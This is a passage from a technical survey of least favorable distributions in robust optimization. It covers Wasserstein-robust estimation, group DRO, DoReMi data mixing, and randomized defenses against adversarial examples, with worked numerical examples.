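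The growth condition stops Nature from sending a tiny probability ever farther away. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives an example of what can happen without it. Suppose the only data point is 0, the loss is $\max\{0,z-1\}$ whatever the decision, the cost is distance and the budget is 1/2. Nature can put probability $1/(2r)$ on the outcome $r$, for an expected loss of $1/2-1/(2r)$. This approaches 1/2 as $r$ grows but never reaches it, so no distribution is least favorable. *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of problems, distributions on a limited number of outcomes still come arbitrarily close to the worst-case value.

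When a least favorable distribution exists, it is often a modified copy of the training set. Suppose the loss is the largest of $K$ pieces, each convex in the decision and concave in the outcome. For example, the distance $|z-x|$ has two such pieces, $z-x$ and $x-z$. Shafiee and colleagues show that, under mild further conditions, solving a finite convex program gives a least favorable distribution that splits each data point into at most $K$ shifted copies.

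They also computed such distributions for an image classifier. The images in a worst-case distribution for the trained classifier could fool only the algorithm, while those in the least favorable distribution could also fool a person. Nature can exploit the peculiarities of one fixed classifier, but the least favorable distribution has to be hard for every classifier the learner could have chosen, so its images must themselves be ambiguous.

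### Estimating a signal in noise

In one important problem, the least favorable distribution is normal. Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation*, study a statistician who observes

$$y=Hx+w$$

and wants to estimate the signal $x$ under squared-error loss. She knows the matrix $H$ and knows that the noise $w$ is independent of the signal. For each of the two she has a normal distribution as a starting point, and she allows any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of $\rho_x$ for the signal and $\rho_w$ for the noise. Distance here is the square root of the smallest average squared movement. In one dimension, the squared distance between two normal distributions is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$.

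As with Gamma-minimax rules, the problem ranges from the ordinary Bayesian one (both radii 0) to the ordinary minimax one ($\rho_w=0$ and $\rho_x$ growing without limit).

Nguyen and colleagues bound the value of the game from both sides. For an upper bound, they restrict the statistician to *affine* estimators, which are linear functions of $y$ plus a constant. The error of such an estimator depends only on the means and covariances of signal and noise. For a lower bound, they restrict Nature to normal distributions, against which the best estimator is affine anyway. If the two bounds meet, the affine estimator and the normal distribution form a saddle point. The estimator is then the Bayes rule

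$$\psi^*(y)=\mu_x+A\,(y-H\mu_x-\mu_w),\qquad A=\Sigma_xH^\top\big(H\Sigma_xH^\top+\Sigma_w\big)^{-1},$$

where the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ are those of the least favorable distribution. A convex program finds them.

Suppose $x$ and $w$ are single numbers, $H=1$, and both starting distributions are standard normal, so the ordinary Bayes estimate is $y/2$. If $\rho_x=1$ and $\rho_w=0.5$, the least favorable distribution keeps both means at 0 and raises the standard deviations to 2 and 1.5. The minimax estimate is

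$$\frac{2^2}{2^2+1.5^2}\,y=0.64\,y,$$

and its worst-case error is 1.44, compared with 1.56 for $y/2$. Because the statistician is less sure of the signal's distribution than of the noise's, she gives the measurement more weight.

### A case with no saddle point

Nguyen and colleagues stated that a saddle point exists whenever the starting distributions are normal. In *Exactly or Approximately Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (2025), Ding, Song and colleagues found a counterexample by setting both radii to 2 in the same one-dimensional problem. With these radii, the least favorable distribution has means of 0 and standard deviations of 3. The Bayes estimate against it is $y/2$, with an error of 4.5.

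But $y/2$ does worse against another distribution in the set, where the signal has mean $\sqrt3$, the noise has mean $-\sqrt3$, and both have standard deviation 2. The signal and noise are each at distance $\sqrt{3+1}=2$ from the standard normal. Their means cancel in $y$, so the estimate is too low by $\sqrt3$ on average, and the error is 5.

The usual theorems do not rule this out, because the ambiguity set is not convex. It contains only distributions in which signal and noise are independent, but they can be dependent in a mixture of two such distributions.

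Allowing mixtures would restore the saddle point here. A statistician who knew the shifted means would add $\sqrt3$ to $y/2$ and cut her error to 2. If a fair coin instead decided whether the means were $\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$ or the reverse, the measurement would have the same distribution in both cases and give no evidence about the coin. The best estimate would then be $y/2$, with an error of 5, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 5. Since $y/2$ does guarantee 5, it is minimax. It is also Bayes against the least favorable distribution inside the set, but its error there is 4.5, which is below its worst-case error by the duality gap of 0.5.

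Ding and colleagues prove that a saddle point exists whenever the radii are small enough, which in this example, with equal radii, means at most 1. They also give an exact test for larger radii. When it fails, they compute the best linear estimator, whose worst-case error is an upper bound on the minimax error.

The difficulty does not arise if Nature's choices reduce to a convex, compact set of covariance matrices. *On the Global Optimality of Linear Policies* (2025) uses such a set and Sion's theorem to prove that a problem of controlling a noisy system has a Nash equilibrium in linear policies.

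### Least favorable distributions with few points

The program of Shafiee and colleagues can turn $N$ data points into as many as $KN$. In August 2026, Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, proved that some least favorable distribution needs at most

$$\min\{N+n+1,\;KN\}$$

points, where $n$ is the number of parameters in the decision. For 1,000 data points, 20 parameters and 10 pieces, the limit falls from 10,000 points to 1,021.

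The proof bounds the number of points by counting constraints. Once the possible locations are fixed, Nature's weights solve a linear program with $N$ constraints on how much probability leaves each data point, one on the transport budget, and $n$ that keep the decision optimal. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more positive weights than constraints, so some least favorable distribution has at most $N+n+1$ points. For a fixed decision, the $n$ optimality constraints disappear, so a worst-case distribution needs at most $N+1$ points. Chen and colleagues construct problems in which every least favorable distribution needs all $N+n+1$ points, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

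Chen and colleagues warn that computing a least favorable distribution and then training on it as if it were ordinary data may not give the robust decision, because decisions can tie under that distribution, as they do in matching pennies. In the Wasserstein version of the van problem, every position from kilometer 3 to kilometer 5 has the same average distance, 4.33 km, under the least favorable distribution. A solver could therefore return kilometer 5, whose worst-case distance is 4.67 km. According to Chen and colleagues, most DRO methods that work in these two steps rely on the optimal decision being unique, as it is when the loss is strictly convex in the decision.

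Their own algorithm computes both sides of the saddle point together by simulating repeated play, much like the algorithms for minimax estimation. It needs on the order of $1/\zeta^2$ rounds to reach an error of $\zeta$. The average of Nature's replies can have very many points, so a further program compresses it to $N+n+1$ points. Nature's reply to the final decision alone would have even fewer points, but it would not be least favorable, because other decisions could do much better against it.

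### Checking the ambiguity set

A radius of 0.146 nats means little to a dispatcher, but she can judge the least favorable distribution for that radius, which shows how often calls would come from each place.

Suppose a clerk recorded the third call at kilometer 100 instead of 10. The ordinary median is still kilometer 4, but with the same Kullback–Leibler ball as before, the minimax position moves from kilometer 4.63 to kilometer 49.63. It moves this far because the least favorable distribution places half of all calls at kilometer 100, which anyone who knows the road would see is wrong. *DORO* (2021) describes the same problem in machine learning. Outliers have high losses, so DRO tends to give them large weights, which lowers performance and makes training unstable.

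If the least favorable distribution looks absurd, the decision maker can correct the data, shrink the ball or change its shape, for example by penalizing implausible moves more heavily. The original guarantee held for every distribution in the ball, but she was giving up performance to protect against cases she does not believe in. A plausible least favorable distribution is weaker evidence about whether the ball is well chosen, because the true distribution may still lie outside it.

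The check also requires a saddle point. In the counterexample of Ding and colleagues, a statistician who inspected the least favorable distribution would see two normal distributions with mean 0 and miss the opposite shifts in the means that hurt her estimate. She should first confirm that her rule's worst-case loss equals its loss under the least favorable distribution.

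## Worst-group training as reweighted training, from 2018

A ball of distributions around the training data can include some that nobody expects to encounter. A learner who knows which groups her data come from can instead consider only distributions that mix those groups in different proportions. Weihua Hu and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for changes in how common each label is, and Yonatan Oren and colleagues in 2019 for changes in the sources of a language model's text. Researchers now call the method *group DRO*.

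Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used worst-group training to stop image and text classifiers from relying on misleading cues. In their Waterbirds dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained by ERM classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

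### The worst mixture is a single group

Let $P_1,\dots,P_m$ be the distributions of the groups, and let $R_g(\theta)=\mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell(\theta,Z)]$ be the expected loss of model $\theta$ in group $g$. Nature picks weights $q_g$ that are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the learner solves

$$\min_\theta\max_q\sum_{g=1}^m q_gR_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_g R_g(\theta).$$

The two sides are equal because, for a fixed model, Nature maximizes the loss by putting all its weight on the group with the highest loss, just as a prior can put all its weight on the worst state. The worst-case distribution is therefore a single group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), for example, groups patients by the combination of medical tests they had, and its robust model minimizes the highest group loss.

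The least favorable distribution has to be hard for every model, so it is usually a mixture of several groups. Sagawa and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives conditions under which training on such a mixture can produce the robust model. Suppose the loss is continuous and convex in $\theta$, and the set of models and the ambiguity set $\mathcal Q$ are both convex and compact. If $\theta^*$ minimizes the worst-case loss over $\mathcal Q$, then it is also a minimizer of the average loss under some $Q^*$ in $\mathcal Q$.

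The proof uses the converse of the saddle-point theorem. The expected loss is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $Q$, so max-min equals min-max by Sion's theorem, and compactness guarantees a least favorable $Q^*$. Every minimax rule is then Bayes against $Q^*$, so $\theta^*$ minimizes the average loss under $Q^*$. In group DRO, $Q^*$ is a mixture of the group distributions with weights $q_g^*$. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the training data, ERM can reproduce that mixture by weighting each of the group's examples by $q_g^*/p_g$.

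Finding these weights generally requires solving the robust problem first, so the proposition doesn't make that problem easier to solve. The proposition also depends on convexity, and Sagawa and colleagues give a nonconvex example in which no such weights exist.

### Two groups and one prediction

Suppose a learner must predict a single number $c$ for everyone, with squared-error loss. Outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1 in the first group, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The expected losses are

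$$R_1(c)=1+c^2,\qquad R_2(c)=3+(c-2)^2.$$

The two losses are equal at $c=1.5$, where both are 3.25. A smaller $c$ would raise the second loss and a larger one would raise the first, so 1.5 is the robust prediction. If the second group has weight $w$, the weighted mean, $2w$, minimizes the average loss, and it equals 1.5 when $w=0.75$. Worst-group training is therefore the same as ordinary training with a weight of 0.75 on the second group, whatever that group's share of the data.

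If the second group supplies 10% of the data, the methods compare as follows:

| Training method | Weight on second group | Prediction | First group's loss | Second group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 6.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Group DRO | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

Group DRO nearly halves the worst-group loss compared with ERM, but it raises the average loss on the original data from 1.56 to 3.25.

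For variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the robust weight on the second group is

$$w^*=\frac12+\frac{v_2-v_1}{2d^2},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If the second variance rises from 3 to 5, $w^*$ reaches 1 and the prediction moves to 2. The learner now ignores the first group's data, because the second group's outcomes are so noisy. No prediction can reduce that noise, but the criterion counts it as loss all the same. The weights therefore do not estimate how common each group will be.

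### Learning the model and the weights together

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm alternates between updating the group weights and updating the model. It starts with equal weights. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an example from it and multiplies that group's weight by $\exp(\eta\times\text{the example's loss})$, where $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that example, with the size of the adjustment proportional to the group's new weight.

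In the example above, equal weights lead to a prediction of 1 and losses of 2 and 4, so the second group's weight tends to rise. When it reaches 0.75, the losses are equal and neither weight tends to change.

With convex losses and some bounds on the losses and parameters, the worst-group loss of the averaged model approaches the minimax value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The underlying theorem bounds the duality gap, so the averaged group weights also become approximately least favorable. Neither guarantee covers deep networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters. Worst-group training took less than 5% longer than ordinary training in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

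### Experiments from 2019 to 2026

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with the obvious fixed weighting, which samples every group equally often. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and blond men are rare, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group:

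| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal group weights | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, equal weighting did worse than ERM, apparently because it put too much weight on the rare group and so did worse on the others. For these results, Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early and tuned each method's regularization. They also let group DRO add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, because small groups are easier to overfit.

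The advantage over reweighting looks smaller today. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 69.6% on MultiNLI for a later version of equal sampling and 78.5% for its own method, which learns a weight for each example and retrains only the network's last layer. The groups did not have equal total weight in its best models. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that last-layer retraining helps mainly because the data it uses are better balanced across groups. They note that exactly equal balance is often close to optimal, but not always optimal.

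*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports 94.1% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, both above group DRO, and 75.3% on MultiNLI, below group DRO. The tables repeat the 2019 figures for group DRO, so these comparisons don't use new runs of it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) states that it took all its group DRO numbers from earlier papers and retrained nothing.

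Group DRO also depends on a complete list of groups. Suppose that in the numerical example 80% of people belong to the first group, 10% to the second and 10% to an unlisted third group with mean −2 and variance 1. ERM predicts 0, and its loss in the third group is 5. Group DRO over the two listed groups predicts 1.5, which raises that loss to 13.25.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a general version of this. However the data are divided into two or more groups, there is at least one group for which, if it is left out, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group. This harm does not always occur. When they revealed only one identity category at a time in tests on a dataset of toxic comments, group DRO's worst-group accuracy over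 all categories was between 63% and 67%, compared with 48% for ERM.

### When the network fits every training example

Group weights affect the result only if the model has to trade one group's loss against another's. If the learner in the numerical example could predict a separate number for each group, she would choose 0 and 2 under any positive weights.

A large network can even fit every training example. Suppose some model has zero loss on all of them. Losses cannot be negative, so a weighted average with positive weights on every group is zero only if every group's loss is zero. All such weightings therefore have the same minimizers, which also minimize the worst-group loss. The value of the game is 0, and every mixture of groups is least favorable. Proposition 1's conclusion still holds, but it no longer helps the learner choose a model.

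Sagawa and colleagues saw this in practice. With a standard penalty on large network weights, ERM and group DRO both fit the CelebA training data almost perfectly, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group at test time. With a penalty 1,000 times as strong, neither could fit all the training data. ERM lost accuracy on the rare group, and its worst-group test accuracy fell to 37.8%, while group DRO's rose to 86.7%. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) repeated the comparison for group DRO only and got similar figures, 42.0% and 85.4%.

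For classifiers trained with log loss, the loss approaches zero without reaching it, so the path of training matters. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that example weights influence a network early in training, but less over time if the network can separate the classes. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the weights' influence. They asked why a penalty should have to be tuned for the weights to work.

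*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) concludes that reweighting and most forms of DRO cannot by themselves make such networks robust. A theorem in *Contextures* (2025) gives conditions under which all these methods converge to the same model as ERM. Among other conditions, each example's weight must stabilize during training and remain positive. The result may also depend on the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that earlier demonstrations of the failure had all used losses that, like log loss, shrink exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer.

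In this regime, the optimizer, the stopping time and the penalty determine which of the many well-fitting models the learner gets, so knowing the group weights is not enough to identify the model.

### MixMax: choosing functions instead of parameters

Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, recover the correspondence for flexible models by letting the learner choose any bounded function from inputs to predictions. This helps because log loss and squared error are convex in a network's predictions, though not in its parameters. They prove that, for finitely many groups and a bounded, continuous loss that is convex in the prediction, some minimizer of the average loss on the least favorable mixture is also a minimax function. The proof uses a version of Sion's theorem that requires only Nature's set to be compact, and the set of group weights always is.

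This does not contradict the zero-loss result. A network that memorizes its training labels predicts those same labels under any weighting. Thudi and Maddison instead assume that the learner can find the best predictions for each mixture's true distribution. Those predictions depend on the weights if the groups have different label probabilities for the same input.

The least favorable mixture is also easier to find in this setting. Its Bayes risk is the average entropy of the label given the input under log loss, and the average conditional variance under squared error. Both are concave in the group weights. Suppose there is only one input and a label has probability 0.9 in one group and 0.2 in another. Giving the first group weight 3/7 makes the label's probability 0.5 in the mixture. This is the minimax forecast, and its log loss is 1 bit in both groups. Equal weights would give a forecast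 of 0.55 and a worst-group log loss of 1.09 bits. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.7, no mixture could reach 0.5, and the least favorable mixture would put all the weight on the second group.

In practice, the method starts by training a separate model $f_g$ on each group. For weights $\lambda_g$, it combines their predictions as

$$f_\lambda(x)=\frac{\sum_g\lambda_g\,p_g(x)f_g(x)}{\sum_g\lambda_g\,p_g(x)},$$

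where $p_g(x)$ is the density of input $x$ in group $g$. It then increases the weights of groups in which the combined model has a high loss, using an exponential update like the one in group DRO. When the weights settle, the learner can keep the combined model or train a new one on the weighted data.

Thudi and Maddison tested the method with XGBoost, which builds predictions from many decision trees and for which no group DRO method existed. They compared the method with equal group weights in 12 settings drawn from census and face-attribute data. In three settings, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.6, 2.3 and 3.2 percentage points, which are relative gains of 2.8% to 5.9% (the paper's introduction gives 2.3% to 5.9%). In the other nine, the difference was at most 0.4 points in either direction. The gains tended to be larger where separate models for each group would have done much better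 than the equally weighted model.

The method has to estimate how the inputs are distributed in each group, unless that distribution is the same in all of them. This is hard for images and other high-dimensional data. Training on the least favorable mixture also leaves predictions undetermined for any inputs that occur only in a group to which the mixture gives no weight.

### Choosing training data for language models

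This difficulty doesn't arise for a model that generates text from scratch, because it has no separate inputs. Thudi and Maddison trained small language models on sequences from three artificial sources. They found that their method chose better mixtures of the sources than equal weighting or DoReMi, the best-known worst-case method for choosing a language model's training data.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues introduced DoReMi in 2023. It first trains a small reference model, then trains a small "proxy" model by group DRO, with domains such as web pages, books and code as the groups. It averages the group weights over the proxy run and uses them as the data mixture for a much larger model. As *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) explains, DoReMi defines the worst case by *excess* loss, the proxy's loss minus the reference model's.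 This keeps a domain from getting a large weight merely because its text is hard to predict.

In the example with two groups, subtracting the unavoidable losses of 1 and 3 leaves $c^2$ and $(c-2)^2$. The minimax prediction is then 1 and the weights are equal, no matter how noisy the second group is.

However, the result depends strongly on the reference model. Suppose the reference comes from the same family as the proxy and exactly minimizes average loss on some mixture $p$. No other model can have a lower loss than the reference in every domain to which $p$ gives weight, so the smallest worst-case excess loss is 0, which the reference itself attains, and $p$ is a least favorable mixture. With exact training, the method would therefore return the mixture that the developer started with. In the numerical example, a reference trained on the original data predicts 0.2, and the worst-case calculation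 returns 0.2 and the original weight of 0.10.

Real training stops well short of an exact minimum, so DoReMi's weights do move, but they also depend on the details of the proxy run. The 2026 paper on Bayesian domain reweighting found that noisy losses can make the weights oscillate widely. *Chameleon* (2025) found that the weights from DoReMi and a related method either changed with the length of proxy training or settled slowly.

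A small model's least favorable mixture need not be least favorable for a large one, because the larger model may have different trade-offs between domains. The evidence that mixtures transfer is experimental. *Chameleon*, which chooses weights by a different method, found that weights from a model with 82 million parameters worked well for one with 1.2 billion.

Worst-case mixing is only one approach. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, defines the general problem as finding the mixture that gives the best performance, usually measured by loss on a held-out set. A developer who minimizes that loss has to decide in advance how much each kind of text matters in the set.

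Recent work keeps the worst-case criterion but tries to make the weights more stable. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) adds a Kullback–Leibler penalty to the weight updates and tests the rule by further training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The trial, which the paper describes as preliminary, measured average accuracy across tasks, so it does not show how the worst domain fared. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies worst-case mixing to a model that learns from several teacher models. A few outliers can dominate the worst case, so the paper follows earlier work in combining DRO with robust statistics, including Huber's 1964 estimator.

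## Nonconvex losses and deterministic models: when no least favorable distribution exists

Worst-group training can match training on reweighted data when the loss is convex in the model's parameters. The losses of neural networks are not, and developers usually deploy one fixed model instead of drawing one at random. The match can then fail even in a tiny problem. Suppose a learner has to choose one of three models:

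| Model | Loss in first group | Loss in second group | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model C has the lowest worst-case loss. But if the second group has weight $w$, the average loss is $w$ for A and $1-w$ for B. One of these is always 0.5 or less, so C never has the lowest average loss, and no reweighting of the data would lead the learner to choose it.

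If Nature moves first, its best choice is equal weights, which give A and B an average loss of 0.5 each. Max-min is therefore 0.5 and min-max is 0.6, a duality gap of 0.1. A learner who tosses a fair coin between A and B has an expected loss of 0.5 in each group, which closes the gap and is lower than C's loss in both groups.

Equal weights still have the largest Bayes risk, so they are least favorable in the usual sense, but no distribution makes the robust *model*, C, optimal. C is admissible if the learner can choose only among the three models, but the coin toss dominates it, so Wald's theorem provides no prior that would justify choosing C.

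Sagawa and colleagues give a continuous example with two data points and one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The robust choice has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Every weighting of the two points leads to a different choice, with a worst-case loss of 1.0. These two loss curves behave in the same way:

$$\ell_1(\theta)=\theta+0.4\,\theta(1-\theta),\qquad \ell_2(\theta)=1-\theta+0.4\,\theta(1-\theta).$$

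Both losses are 0.6 at $\theta=1/2$, and everywhere else one of them is above 0.6. Any weighted average of the two losses is concave, so its minimum is at $\theta=0$ or $\theta=1$, where one of the losses is 1.

### What remains true locally

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove a weaker result that doesn't need convexity. If there are finitely many groups with differentiable losses, then at any local minimum of the worst-group loss, the average loss on some mixture of the groups has zero gradient. If no weighted average of the groups' gradients were zero, a hyperplane would separate them all from zero, and there would be a direction in which every group's loss falls. A small step in that direction would lower the worst-group loss, so the model could not be a local minimum.

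However, a point with zero gradient can be a maximum. With equal weights, the average of the two curves above is $0.5+0.4\,\theta(1-\theta)$, which has zero slope at the robust choice, $\theta=1/2$, but is highest there. Słowik and Bottou give a similar example with losses $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a small term that keeps $w$ from diverging. The robust choice is $w=0$, where both losses are about 0.76 and the equally weighted average has a local maximum. A learner who knew the right weights and trained by gradient descent would move away from the robust model.

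Adjusting the weights during training may not help. Suppose the learner starts at $\theta=0$, repeatedly raises the weight of the group with the higher loss, and lets the model settle after each change. The second group's loss is 1, so its weight rises. The model stays at 0 until that weight passes 0.7, then moves to 1. The first group then has the higher loss, and the process reverses. With exponential updates like those in group DRO, the model eventually spends about half its time at each end. A model drawn at random from a long run therefore has an expected loss of about 0.5 in each group, but the last model has a worst-group loss of 1.

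Słowik and Bottou describe this kind of jump but doubt that it matters much for large networks. Measurements of the loss around trained networks have found it nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved upward in a few, with only weak downward curvature. Słowik and Bottou call it "a safe bet" that larger networks often avoid the problem, but they do not prove it. A network large enough to fit every training example also has the earlier difficulty that group weights no longer determine which model the learner gets.

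They also prove a converse, in which the worst case measures each group's loss from its own baseline $r_g$, as DoReMi does with the losses of its reference model:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\big(R_g(\theta)-r_g\big).$$

A model that is a local minimum of a weighted average is also a local minimum of this problem if the baselines equal its own group losses, for the same reason that DoReMi, with exact training, would return the mixture it started with. Model A, for example, is the worst-case choice when the baselines are 0 and 1. Every reweighted model is therefore at least a local solution to some worst-case problem, but the baselines in that problem may make a loss of 1 in one group count as no worse than a loss of 0 in another.

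### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier, such as a photograph with pixel changes too small to notice. In the usual model, an adversary can move each input by at most a distance $\varepsilon$. The ambiguity set contains every distribution the adversary can produce this way. It resembles a Wasserstein ball, except that the limit applies to each data point rather than to the average distance moved.

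Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a version of this game that also penalizes the adversary's changes. They proved that this version has no equilibrium if the classifier and adversary are both deterministic.

The difficulty resembles matching pennies. Suppose the adversary can fool one classifier by shifting an image to the left and another by shifting it to the right, but no single shift fools both. If the developer picks between the classifiers by tossing a coin, any attack on that image works at most half the time. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for this benefit. The adversarial risk of the randomized classifier equals the average adversarial risk of its members minus the average, over the data,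 of the difference between two probabilities. The first is the probability of drawing a classifier that the adversary could fool if it knew the draw. The second is the highest probability with which any single change to the data point would fool the drawn classifier.

One of their examples has two classes and four data points, one with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/6 each. The best linear classifiers have a risk of 1/3 under attack, but choosing between two of them by coin toss lowers the risk to 1/4. A more extreme example has one data point, and each classifier's boundary touches the circle of radius $\varepsilon$ around it at a different spot. The adversary can fool any one classifier by moving the point to the spot where that classifier's boundary touches the circle, but if the developer chooses the boundary's direction uniformly at random, the risk falls from 1 to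 0.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that randomizing over classifiers closes the duality gap in general. The adversary can also randomize, for instance by moving an image left or right with equal probability. The expected loss is linear in each player's distribution, and the adversary's set of distributions is convex and compact, so the loss need not be convex in the network's parameters. The loss must be bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. Classification error for a continuous network meets these conditions if ties count as errors.

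A least favorable attack distribution then always exists. If the list of classifiers is finite, an exact minimax lottery exists too. In general, the theorem guarantees only lotteries that come arbitrarily close to minimax. When an exact lottery over finitely many classifiers exists, those classifiers all perform equally well against the least favorable attack, as the guesses do in matching pennies, so training a single network on the attacked data is not guaranteed to produce a robust one.

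### The cost of randomizing

Meunier and colleagues tested lotteries over two to four networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Accuracy under attack improved by just over 1% compared with training one network on attacked images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They ran each set-up twice and reported the better run, so the evidence for such a small gain is weak.

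Pinot and colleagues reported a larger improvement, from 42% to 55% accuracy under attack. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that later work found existing randomized ensembles more vulnerable than first claimed. Finding the strongest attack on a randomized ensemble is usually NP-hard, so an ensemble can look robust because the attack used to test it was weak.

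In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a method that updates the networks and their probabilities together while sampling attacks at random. They proved that an idealized version, with continuous time and a full distribution over networks, converges to an equilibrium. The proof does not directly cover the practical algorithm, which uses a fixed number of networks and discrete steps.

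These guarantees also assume that the adversary cannot see or influence the random draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that an attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 1/2 chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%.

For critical decisions, developers may want the same input to always get the same label. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to achieve this for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. The developer draws a batch of noise in advance and reuses it for every input. With high probability, the resulting deterministic classifier has a worst-case loss closely related to the original's. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options the adversary has.

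### Two classes, and more than two

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomized binary classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier labels input $x$ as 1. For each threshold $\alpha$, define a deterministic classifier that labels $x$ as 1 whenever $h(x)>\alpha$. Drawing $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1 reproduces the randomized classifier.

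To attack an input whose true label is 0, the adversary picks the nearby input with the highest $h$. That input fools every threshold rule that any nearby input could fool, so knowing $\alpha$ would not help the adversary. (Huber's clipped likelihood ratio had the same nested structure.) The average risk of the threshold rules is therefore no higher than the randomized classifier's, so at least one of them does at least as well.

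In the example with four data points, one threshold rule gives label 1 if *either* linear classifier does, and the other gives label 1 only if *both* do. Their risks average 1/4. Every deterministic risk here is a multiple of 1/6, so one of the two rules has a risk of at most 1/6. That rule has lower risk than the best lottery over linear classifiers, although it is not linear.

The developer has to choose the combination carefully. Dbouk and Shanbhag construct two linear classifiers whose average is less robust than either one, whereas a lottery, which picks a classifier at random, is never less robust than its worst member.

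If the developer can choose any function, robust learning again coincides with Bayes-optimal learning for two classes. According to *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), there is an optimal attack such that a robust classifier picks the more probable label under that attack. When both labels are equally probable, not every way of breaking the tie is robust.

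With three or more classes, a deterministic classifier may do worse than a randomized one, even if it can be any function. Suppose the data are three equally likely images of a cat, a dog and a fox. For each pair there is an in-between image that the adversary can reach from either one, but no image is reachable from all three. A deterministic classifier must give each in-between image a single label, so it can protect at most one of the three originals, and its risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two possible labels for each in-between image with equal probability has a risk of 1/2. With only two classes, at least two of the originals would share a label, so the image between them could be given a label that is correct for both.

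Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, constructed several distributions where randomizing significantly lowers the best achievable risk. They also identified three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomizing to help.

### The order of play in training

In adversarial training, the learner commits to a network before the adversary responds. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have a similar order, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator then tries to distinguish it from real data. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) argue in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that researchers had often analyzed such problems as if both players moved at once.

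If the loss is $\sin(x+y)$, whoever moves second can set the loss to any value between −1 and 1. So min-max is 1, max-min is −1, and no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, even locally. If both players can pick angles uniformly at random, the value is 0. Farzan Farnia and Asuman Ozdaglar showed in 2020 that GAN games may also have no equilibrium. They proposed an alternative solution that keeps the generator as the first mover.

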